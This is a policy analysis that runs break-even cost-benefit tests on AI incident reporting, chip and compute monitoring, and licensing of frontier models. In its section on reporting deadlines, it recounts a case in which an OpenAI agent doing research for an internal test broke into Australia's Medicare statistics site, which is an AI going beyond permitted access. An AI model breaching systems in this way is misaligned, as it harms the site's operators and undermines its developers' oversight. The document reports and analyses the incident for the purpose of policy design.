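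The agency considered a break-even analysis and quoted the question from Circular A-4, but it didn't calculate a threshold. Instead, it asked the public how much a substantial incident costs, how many there would be each year, and how much early notice would help. It also suggested using a loss of $52 million per incident, a figure from a study of 1,893 incidents over ten years. Of those incidents, 95 percent cost less than that.

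CISA's yearly cost figure of $244.6 million, which discounts future spending at 2 percent, is enough to finish the calculation. The agency's estimates of hours and wages imply about 15,800 incident reports a year, excluding follow-up reports and separate reports of ransom payments.

| Loss per incident | Incidents the rule must prevent each year | As a share of reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| $266,000 (typical incident in the study) | 920 | 5.8 percent |
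| $25 million (average in the study) | 9.8 | 0.06 percent |
| $52 million (CISA's suggestion) | 4.7 | 0.03 percent |

At $52 million per prevented incident, the rule seems almost certain to pass the test, but that figure is reasonable only if the prevented incidents are much worse than average. If all 15,800 reported incidents cost that much, the total would be about $820 billion a year. *CIRCIA*, a briefing for Congress (Jaikaran, 2024), cites an estimate that all cybercrime would cost the United States over $450 billion in 2024, so $52 million can't be the average loss from the reported incidents.

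Comparing the rule's cost with the total yearly loss is safer. The incidents in the study caused about $4.7 billion of losses a year, so the rule would have to prevent 5.2 percent of that to break even. If the total is instead $450 billion, the rule would have to prevent only 0.05 percent. The lower total leaves out every incident without a published loss, while the higher one includes crimes that the rule wouldn't affect, so the true threshold probably lies between these two percentages. Even for ordinary hacking, which happens every day, uncertainty about losses changes the required risk reduction by a factor of almost 100.

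The costs and benefits also depend on the baseline of existing reporting requirements. Jaikaran reports that a government review found more than 50 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. CISA would excuse organisations that already send similar information to another agency, but only if the two agencies have an agreement to share it. Without an agreement, an organisation would pay to report the same incident twice, and the government might learn nothing new from the second report.

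### Would a deadline have helped in the Medicare case?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

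Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government emails and text messages. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They started checking the flaw after the weekend and took the site offline on Tuesday 15 September.

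The site stayed online with the flaw for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it, and the agency took five days to respond. The next table shows what different deadlines would have changed, assuming OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and the agency still took five days to respond.

| Deadline after discovery | Latest date for the report | Days from breach to shutdown |
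|---|---|---|
| No deadline (what happened) | 10 September | 88 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 74 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 62 |
| 24 hours | 13 August | 60 |

Even the strictest deadline would have left the site open for two months, because the deadline period starts only when the company discovers the breach. Monitoring would have made a bigger difference. If OpenAI had noticed the breach within a week and reported it within 72 hours, the agency could have closed the site after 15 days.

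The wording of a deadline can also let a company delay its report. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI explained the gap between August and September by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". If the deadline is counted only from when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, the company might argue that it needed those weeks to form a belief. A law can limit this problem by requiring a short first notice and allowing corrections later. CISA's proposal lets organisations send new information in a follow-up report.

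The existing US rules would probably not have helped. The breach caused no death or injury, so it seems to fall outside SB 53 for the same reason as the Hugging Face attack. Even if SB 53 had applied, the report would have gone to California. CISA's rule requires the victim to report, but Services Australia didn't know that anyone had broken in. When an AI agent causes a breach, the developer may be the only one who knows, so a useful reporting duty would require the developer to tell the victim as well as the government.

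Companies and agencies also miss deadlines. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of Services Australia's record in reporting data breaches to Australia's privacy regulator. Of 165 notices, 117 came 50 or more days after the agency learned of the breach. An internal audit had already found in 2023 that the agency wasn't finishing its assessments within the 30 days the law allows.

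Suppose criminals had a 5 percent chance per year of finding the same flaw and using it to do $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so an earlier report that closed the site 14 days sooner would have saved about $19,000 in expected losses. This is more than the average cost of a report under CISA's rule, but far less than the $500,000 a report might cost under an AI law. A duty that uncovered only incidents like this one would fail the break-even test. To pass, it would have to help prevent a much worse incident or give the government information it can use elsewhere.

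Ziosi and colleagues consider learning a central purpose of SB 53, which aims to give policymakers better evidence before they write further rules. The 4.8 percent figure doesn't include this benefit. Suppose that without the reports, the government would have a 10 percent chance each year of adopting a useless rule costing the country $500 million, and the reports would prevent this mistake. They would then be worth $50 million a year, enough to pay for the whole duty even if they never stopped an attack. But the government could also learn the wrong lesson from the reports, since a frightening but harmless incident could persuade it to adopt a useless rule.

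### Confidentiality, compelled speech and reuse

A collection of incident reports would be valuable to hackers. At CISA's public meetings in June 2026, some participants warned about gathering details of many organisations' systems and unfixed flaws in one place (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). Reports from AI developers might also describe how to get around a model's safeguards.

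An analyst can add a term for leaks, as for abuse. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that hackers stole the reports and did $500 million of damage, the expected cost would be $5 million a year. The duty's total cost would rise to $55 million, and the risk reduction required in the ordinary-loss scenario would rise from 5 to 5.5 percent. Asking for less technical detail would reduce the danger, but it could make the reports less useful.

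The 2022 law exempts the cyber reports from freedom-of-information requests. This protects trade secrets and descriptions of flaws, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether officials use the reports. CISA has to publish anonymous summaries every quarter, which would give outsiders at least some of that information.

A reporting duty also has a different kind of cost because it compels speech, and the US Constitution limits the government's power to do that. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law probably exceeded this limit by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Requiring a developer to state that a model broke into a website on a certain date is easier to defend than requiring it to publish its opinion of the catastrophic risks it creates.

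Someone who treats freedom from compelled speech as an absolute limit would remove the second requirement before doing the calculation. If the burden on speech can instead be given a dollar value, we can solve for the value at which the duty breaks even. In the extreme-loss scenario, the duty prevents $480 million of expected loss at a cost of $50 million, for a net benefit of $430 million. With ten developers, it breaks even if the burden on each one's freedom of speech is valued at $43 million a year. In the ordinary-loss scenario, the duty costs more than the losses it prevents even before counting this burden, unless it also makes companies more careful.

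Reports may also contain information about innocent people, such as their conversations with a chatbot. Suppose the duty removes 6.7 percent of the risk, so its benefits exceed its cost by $17 million a year in the ordinary-loss scenario. If officials read the private conversations of 10,000 innocent people each year, the duty breaks even when the average person's loss is $1,700. The loss could be much larger for someone who told a chatbot about an illness or a crime and then became the subject of an unrelated investigation.

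Jaikaran explains that under the cyber-incident law, regulators may not use a report to take action against the company that filed it, though they can act on the same facts if they learn them another way. Agencies may use reports to investigate crimes. If a company fails to report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, CISA can pass the information it obtains to prosecutors and regulators, which gives companies a reason to report before they are forced to.

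These limits affect safety as well as civil liberties. After OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. That may be justified, but other developers will notice what happened to a company that reported its own breach. If fear of prosecution reduced the filing rate from 80 to 60 percent, the reports would remove 3.6 percent of the risk instead of 4.8. In the ordinary-loss scenario, the lost protection would be worth $12 million a year. To offset this, prosecutions would have to prevent at least that much harm by making developers more careful.

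## Testing the monitoring of computing power

A reporting duty relies on what AI companies notice and disclose. Compute monitoring tracks the chips, data centres or cloud customers that could train or run powerful models, so officials can learn some things without the developer's help. At an assumed cost of $500 million a year, monitoring has to remove 50 percent of the risk to break even in the ordinary-loss scenario and 5 percent in the extreme-loss scenario. It probably can't remove 50 percent, and whether it can remove 5 percent depends on how quickly its effect fades. Narrower schemes can cost far less, so they need to remove much less of the risk to break even.

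### What each form shows the authority

| Form of monitoring | What the authority sees | Who pays first | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents computing power | Cloud providers | US proposal from 2024; a US rule of November 2026 caps rentals to Chinese firms |
| Registration of large clusters | Who owns the largest groups of linked chips, and where they are | Cluster owners | US proposal from 2024, never final |
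| Reports of large training runs | Which developers have trained models above a set size | Developers | In force in the EU |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where each exported chip is | Chipmakers and exporters, plus a small public office | Chip Security Act pending in Congress |
| Hardware that verifies or limits use | How chips are linked, or how much work they do | Chipmakers, then their customers | Proposals only |

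In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when one trains a large model that could help with hacking. The identity checks were based on an executive order that President Trump signed in 2021, and the training reports were based on a later order that he revoked in 2025.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a different kind of rule in November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, it caps the computing power that Chinese firms can rent. A provider can't apply the cap without knowing who its customers are, so the rule makes identity checks necessary in practice. But it doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese firms could respond by moving their work from Malaysia to Virginia.

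The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model has taken more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The US has no register of clusters, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed something similar, in which companies would notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner.

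The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. In the third method, trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to answer and use that time to calculate the farthest away it could be.

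The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. It was still pending on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance as high as 65 percent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

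Hardware could do more than report its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could help verify how a cluster is set up and limit how many chips work together. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026)).

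### What monitoring costs

The published cost estimates for location checks are low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

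These figures leave out most of what companies might pay. The budget office found that the bill's requirements for private firms would cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which US law treats such requirements as expensive. But that finding covers only requests for information from firms that don't need an export licence. It excludes the cost of adding security features to the chips, because the law doesn't count conditions attached to a licence as requirements.

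Lost sales could cost more than the checks themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the possibility that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. If US chipmakers lost $1 billion of sales a year at a 50 percent profit margin, they would lose $500 million in annual profit. The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment that would have officials analyse the potential costs before they recommend a method.

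The assumed $500 million is for a much broader scheme. It could consist of $100 million for a public office and $40 per customer for cloud providers to check the identity and workloads of 10 million customers. The total exceeds the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for all of BIS, the agency involved, in fiscal year 2027, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

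### Why the effect fades

To remove half of the risk, monitoring would have to expose most dangerous projects, and officials would have to stop most of those exposed. If both rates were 70 percent, the risk would fall by only 49 percent, and the scheme would be just short of breaking even in the ordinary-loss scenario. The 5 percent reduction needed in the extreme-loss scenario is much easier to reach, since exposing a quarter of the projects and stopping a fifth of those would be enough.

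Keeping the risk reduction above 5 percent is harder, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computing power needed falls a little less than threefold each year.

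If the requirement falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, which is far below California's threshold and just above the EU's. After a third year, it would fall below the EU's threshold too. At the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, matching the model would still take about 3 × 10^25 operations after two years, and at the fast end about 3.6 × 10^24.

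Suppose monitoring removes 20 percent of the risk in its first year and half as much in each year after that. The table shows the result in the extreme-loss scenario, without discounting.

| Year | Risk reduction | Loss prevented | Benefit minus $500 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | 10 percent | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 3 | 5 percent | $500 million | 0 |
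| 4 | 2.5 percent | $250 million | −$250 million |
| 5 | 1.25 percent | $125 million | −$375 million |
| All five | 7.75 percent on average | $3.875 billion | $1.375 billion |

The scheme passes the break-even test over the full five years. But closing it after the third year would be better, because the last two years cost $625 million more than the losses they prevent. A law that expires after three years unless officials show that monitoring still works would avoid this waste. In the ordinary-loss scenario, the scheme fails from the start, since it prevents only $200 million of loss in its best year.

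The government could instead lower the threshold every year to keep up. After five years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23, not much more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Far more companies and universities can afford a training run of that size, so the scheme would cost more and intrude on more people.

The assumption that the effect halves every year may be too pessimistic. If the danger comes mainly from the newest models, and their developers keep using more computing power, a fixed threshold will continue to cover them. The effect could then stay at 20 percent, worth $2 billion a year in the extreme-loss scenario. The effect fades if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a deadly virus, because building that ability into a model takes less computing power each year. Anyone who defends a threshold should explain which of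 these dangers it is meant to address.

Openly released models can end the protection sooner, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to train it. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In 2025 the same research group put the gap at about three months. Suppose monitoring removes 20 percent of the risk from a particular ability until an open model has the same ability, and none afterwards. The average reduction over five years is then 4 percent with a one-year lag and 1 percent with a three-month lag, both below the 5 percent required. Monitoring might still catch an attacker who needed thousands of chips to run many copies of the model.

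### How well officials can count chips

Supporters of monitoring point out that chips are much easier to track than software, because anyone can copy a program in seconds, while advanced chips are expensive physical objects made in very few factories. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. A government could therefore start a register by making rules for a handful of companies.

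That is a good reason to think officials can count chips as they leave the factory, but chips become harder to follow once they change hands. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the total through 2025 at the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* (Fernholz) gives an Epoch AI figure of about two million chips for 2024 and 2025. The estimates differ because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and they may also count different kinds of chips.

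Recovering most smuggled chips might not prevent a large training run. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run, so a run of 10^26 operations over 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s. If officials recovered 90 percent of 450,000 smuggled H100s, the remaining 45,000 would still be enough. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model fell by a factor of three each year, about 3,200 would be enough two years later. Enforcement would still help, because the remaining chips would probably belong to many buyers, and a large run needs them in one place or closely connected.

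Chinese firms can also rent chips abroad without smuggling anything. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide two-fifths of China's computing power for AI. A location check would not flag these chips, because they are where they are supposed to be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote cloud access as one of the easiest ways around the export rules, but warns that restricting it would have commercial costs.

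Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises the broader objection that developers have made important advances through better use of memory and artificial training data, without access to the most advanced chips. That supports the case that thresholds decay. But Fernholz reports evidence that hardware still matters. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined leading open models from Chinese companies and found signs that the companies had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The companies would have had little reason to get those chips if they could have done equally well without them.

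### Working out the case for location checks

Suppose the Chip Security Act has a direct cost of $5 million a year, which allows for BIS staff, software and a few inspections. Suppose also that a tenth of the risk comes from projects that use smuggled chips, the checks expose half of those projects, and officials stop a fifth of the ones they learn about. The checks would then reduce the risk by 1 percent (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2). That reduction is worth $10 million a year in the ordinary-loss scenario and $100 million in the extreme one, so the checks pass the break-even test in both.

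The last step in this chain is uncertain because the checks would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip, as Infobae notes. Investigators would have to find the chip or punish the people who moved it. The checks might also deter smugglers, but Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher Tavenner interviewed, calls the size of that effect "unknowable". However, if half of the projects that officials stopped resumed on chips rented abroad, the risk reduction would fall to 0.5 percent, and the checks would only just break even in the ordinary-loss scenario.

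The result is even more sensitive to lost sales. With a 1 percent risk reduction, the checks break even if they cost US chipmakers $5 million of profit a year in the ordinary-loss scenario, or $95 million in the extreme one. At the $500 million loss from the earlier example, they would not break even in either scenario. A cost-based case against the act therefore depends on evidence that foreign buyers would leave, since the cost of the public office hardly affects the result.

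The baseline is also changing, so an analyst should count only what the act adds to Nvidia's own checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since said that it will require companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips to install its location software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

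Feldgoise and his colleagues compared physical inspections with a signal-based method of checking chips' locations in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This result helps officials choose between the two methods, but it doesn't show that either is worth its cost, because the simulation counts the chips found and not the harm prevented.

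Inspections can still be useful when a signal looks suspicious, but a smuggler who knows the date can move the chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice.

### Comparing narrow and broad monitoring

The harm to civil liberties depends mostly on what officials can see and how many people it concerns. A register of 50 large clusters reveals business information about at most 50 owners. A signal-based location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is doing. If providers had to inspect every customer's workload, they could see unpublished research, trade secrets, medical records and a journalist's files. Even an identity check prevents people from renting computing power anonymously.

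The next table compares two hypothetical schemes. In the narrow one, officials register the 50 clusters and ask their owners about large training runs. In the broad one, they also inspect the workloads of 10 million cloud customers. The broad scheme's effect is the five-year average of 7.75 percent.

| | Narrow scheme | Broad scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost per year | $50 million | $500 million |
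| Average risk reduction | 4 percent | 7.75 percent |
| Loss prevented, ordinary-loss scenario | $40 million | $77.5 million |
| Loss prevented, extreme-loss scenario | $400 million | $775 million |
| Benefit minus direct cost, extreme-loss scenario | $350 million | $275 million |

Both schemes fail in the ordinary-loss scenario, the narrow one by $10 million and the broad one by more than $420 million. Both pass in the extreme-loss scenario, but even then, going from the narrow scheme to the broad one costs another $450 million and prevents only another $375 million of loss, so the extra monitoring isn't worthwhile even if nobody minds the inspections.

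If the broad scheme removed 10 percent of the risk, it would prevent $1 billion of loss in the extreme-loss scenario, and its net benefit before counting lost privacy would be $150 million higher than the narrow scheme's. With 10 million customers, the broad scheme is therefore better only if the average customer values the lost privacy at less than $15 a year. This threshold is far higher than the 10 cents per resident for the phone records programme, but the inspections would also reveal far more than a list of calls.

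Mistakes would add to the cost. If providers wrongly suspended one customer in a thousand each year while investigating unusual workloads, and each of those 10,000 customers lost $5,000 of work, the total would be $50 million, a third of the broad scheme's advantage. Avellar suggests checking the use customers declare against company filings and other public records, which would be less intrusive because nobody would have to look at the work itself. However, this would miss a company that lies about its work but has a plausible business.

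Monitoring can also create new dangers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give hackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. A related worry is that the act would force companies to build in a remote off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds by quoting a clause in the bill, which says it can't be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause is a good answer to that worry, but it doesn't deal with ordinary flaws in the location software.

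The formula can show how much of this danger is tolerable. In the ordinary-loss scenario, location checks that remove 1 percent of the risk have a net benefit of $5 million a year. If a flaw in the checks could lead to a $20 billion attack, they would break even when the flaw added 0.025 percentage points to the yearly probability of such an attack, or one extra attack every 4,000 years. In the extreme-loss scenario, the net benefit is $95 million a year, and the checks would break even at one extra attack every 210 years. Critics would need to show that the software adds more risk than this, and supporters would need security tests to rule that out.

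The cost-benefit analysis of hardware that limits use also needs a term for abuse. If every advanced chip needs a licence to run, whoever issues the licences can shut down a critic's website or a rival's research. If the worst misuse would cause a $1 trillion loss, each increase of 0.01 percentage points in its yearly probability adds $100 million to the expected yearly cost. A limit that the manufacturer fixes permanently, such as a maximum number of linked chips, is safer in this respect because officials can't misuse it later. But officials also can't raise the limit for a harmless project or lower it as training gets more efficient, so it would become less effective over time.

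Some alternatives don't require officials to monitor ordinary customers. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Because the rewards come out of the fines, the scheme would need little public money. If these informants exposed 60 percent of the projects that location checks could otherwise uncover, adding the checks would remove only another 0.4 percent of the risk. In the ordinary-loss scenario, that reduction is worth $4 million a year, so the checks would no longer cover their $5 million cost.

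## Testing a licence requirement for AI models

A licence requirement lets officials refuse permission, whereas they only learn what developers are doing through reporting and monitoring. At an assumed cost of $5 billion a year, the requirement would have to remove 50 percent of the risk to break even in the extreme-loss scenario. In the ordinary-loss scenario it would have to remove 500 percent, which is impossible. Almost all of that cost comes from AI products that are delayed or never released, so a requirement that covers few models and is decided within weeks can break even at a much lower risk reduction. Whether it achieves that reduction depends largely on how often developers would have held back dangerous models anyway.

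### What would need a licence

A licence can apply to training a model, releasing it, or running an AI company. In each case the developer has to wait until officials agree. Several US proposals would instead create a veto, which leaves developers free to go ahead unless the government objects. A veto doesn't hold up harmless models, so it should cost less, but officials have to learn of a danger in time to object.

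Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a licence that developers would need to train a model, offer online access to it, or publish its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a licence for the company itself. Lina Khan, the former Federal Trade Commission chair, supports it because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long needed permission to do business. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* also supports licensing, arguing that insurance and liability work only when someone can pay for the harm afterwards.

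Anthropic supports a veto, and its draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar power without requiring a judge's order first, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A group of senators also discussed letting the government block a release, but Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported in late September that the talks had stalled.

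| Proposal | What officials could stop | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher's approval rules | Training, release of weights, online access | A federal agency | Research proposal |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | The company, and the release of high-risk systems | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | Published outline, not yet a bill |
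| FRONTIER Act | Development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | In a House committee, under revision |
| Senate talks | Release of models the government considers unsafe | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Stalled |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Models with a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously hurt | A federal judge | Private draft |

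President Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, which suggested he wouldn't sign new rules (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain while the parties share power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

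In practice, the United States already has something close to a licence requirement. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, states that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Fable 5 returned after 19 days.

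OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration had cleared a broad release by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government had still not published its framework by mid-October.

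### Where the $5 billion comes from

The licensing office and the application forms account for little of the assumed cost. It could break down like this:

| Cost | Assumption | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office and applications | Staff, testing and paperwork | $100 million |
| Delay | Ten models, each held back for three months and each worth $100 million a month more than existing models | $3 billion |
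| Deterred entrants | Five start-ups that would each have produced $200 million of benefits | $1 billion |
| Lost research | Projects that companies and universities drop | $900 million |

Paperwork is a bigger burden for small companies. If an application costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion of revenue spends 0.05 percent of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank spends half its cash. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even the voluntary review could favour established companies.

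If a lack of rivals lets the established companies charge $1 billion more for the same services, the extra $1 billion is a transfer from their customers to their shareholders, which doesn't count as a net cost. The net cost is the value lost when some customers stop using AI because of the higher price, or when a better product never appears.

### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

The cost of a three-month delay depends on how people would have used the model. Suppose an engineering company needs it for a single project worth $300 million. If the project finishes three months late, the company still gets the benefit, and the delay costs about $5 million at a 7 percent discount rate.

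Now suppose hospitals would use the model every day, with a benefit worth $100 million a month. The same delay loses $300 million, because nobody can go back and give patients the help they missed. If a start-up runs out of money during the review and abandons a product worth $300 million, that value is also lost unless another company makes something similar.

The $3 billion estimate for the cost of delay is based on treating every benefit like the hospitals'. If a third of the benefits came from one-off projects, the delay would cost about $2 billion and the whole licence about $4 billion. The licence would still have to reduce risk by 400 percent to break even in the ordinary-loss scenario.

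### Evidence from drugs and nuclear power

In drug licensing, delay also costs much more than fees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges over $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimate that developing an approved drug costs about $2.6 billion on average, including the cost of failures. Companies spent about $1.4 billion of this, and the other $1.2 billion was the return investors gave up while they waited. Companies would run some of the trials even without a licensing law, so the law causes only part of these costs.

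In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) examined laws that charged drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. They estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. At the very most, 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that the FDA approved under these laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, the benefits of faster reviews outweighed the harm.

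The United States has also tried both a veto and a licence for drugs. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. Congress then required FDA approval and proof that the drug worked. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to 16. This drop overstates the law's harm, because new drugs also became rarer abroad and some of the missing ones probably didn't work. But the FDA's most famous success came under the older rules, when it kept thalidomide off the US market. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

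AI resembles drugs only loosely. A drug can stay useful for decades, while a better AI model may appear within months. The FDA aims to complete a standard drug review in ten months, and a review that long could use up most of a model's useful life. Clinical trials can also measure how often a drug harms patients, but no test can measure how often a model will contribute to a disaster.

Other differences strengthen the case for checking AI models before release. A drug mainly harms people who take it, whereas an AI-assisted attack can harm people who have never used AI. A manufacturer can also withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

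Nuclear power is more similar to AI in that an accident can harm a whole region. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year, it would fall to about an eightieth of its original level during a review that long.

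### Fewer models and shorter reviews

The government has considered much faster reviews for AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft of Trump's order allowed up to 90 days of access, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed version allows 30. The next table applies these periods to a licence, assuming the office and applications always cost $100 million a year and the other $4.9 billion falls in proportion to the number of models and the length of the review.

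| Models covered each year | Length of review | Yearly cost | Break-even risk reduction, ordinary loss | Break-even risk reduction, extreme loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 days | $5 billion | 500 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 | 30 days | $1.73 billion | 173 percent | 17 percent |
| 10 | 14 days | $862 million | 86 percent | 8.6 percent |
| 2 | 90 days | $1.08 billion | 108 percent | 11 percent |
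| 2 | 30 days | $427 million | 43 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 2 | 14 days | $252 million | 25 percent | 2.5 percent |

A licence that covers two models and takes 30 days costs less than a tenth of the original version. Cutting the review to 14 days would save another $174 million a year. In the extreme-loss scenario, the 30-day review is worth its extra cost only if the additional 16 days of testing remove at least another 1.7 percent of the risk.

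The requirement might also impose costs on companies that don't yet need a licence. Investors may avoid a start-up because it could someday need one, even if the review takes only two weeks. A rule that covers only the largest developers, as Anthropic's framework does, would reduce that problem for companies that expect to stay small.

A veto could cost about as much as the cheapest licence in the table. Suppose the office again costs $100 million a year, and officials wrongly stop one model for three months every two years. Each mistake costs $300 million, or an average of $150 million a year, which brings the cost of the veto to $250 million a year. To break even in the extreme-loss scenario, it would need to remove 2.5 percent of the risk.

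### What a licence adds to developers' own restraint

A release licence prevents harm only if it covers the dangerous model, reviewers detect the danger, the developer would otherwise have released the model, and the refusal stops others from causing the same harm. Suppose a licence covers the two most capable models each year, which account for 60 percent of the risk, and reviewers detect half of the dangers. Suppose also that developers would otherwise have released 40 percent of the models that reviewers catch, and that refusing permission prevents 80 percent of the harm from those models. The licence then removes 9.6 percent of the risk (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8).

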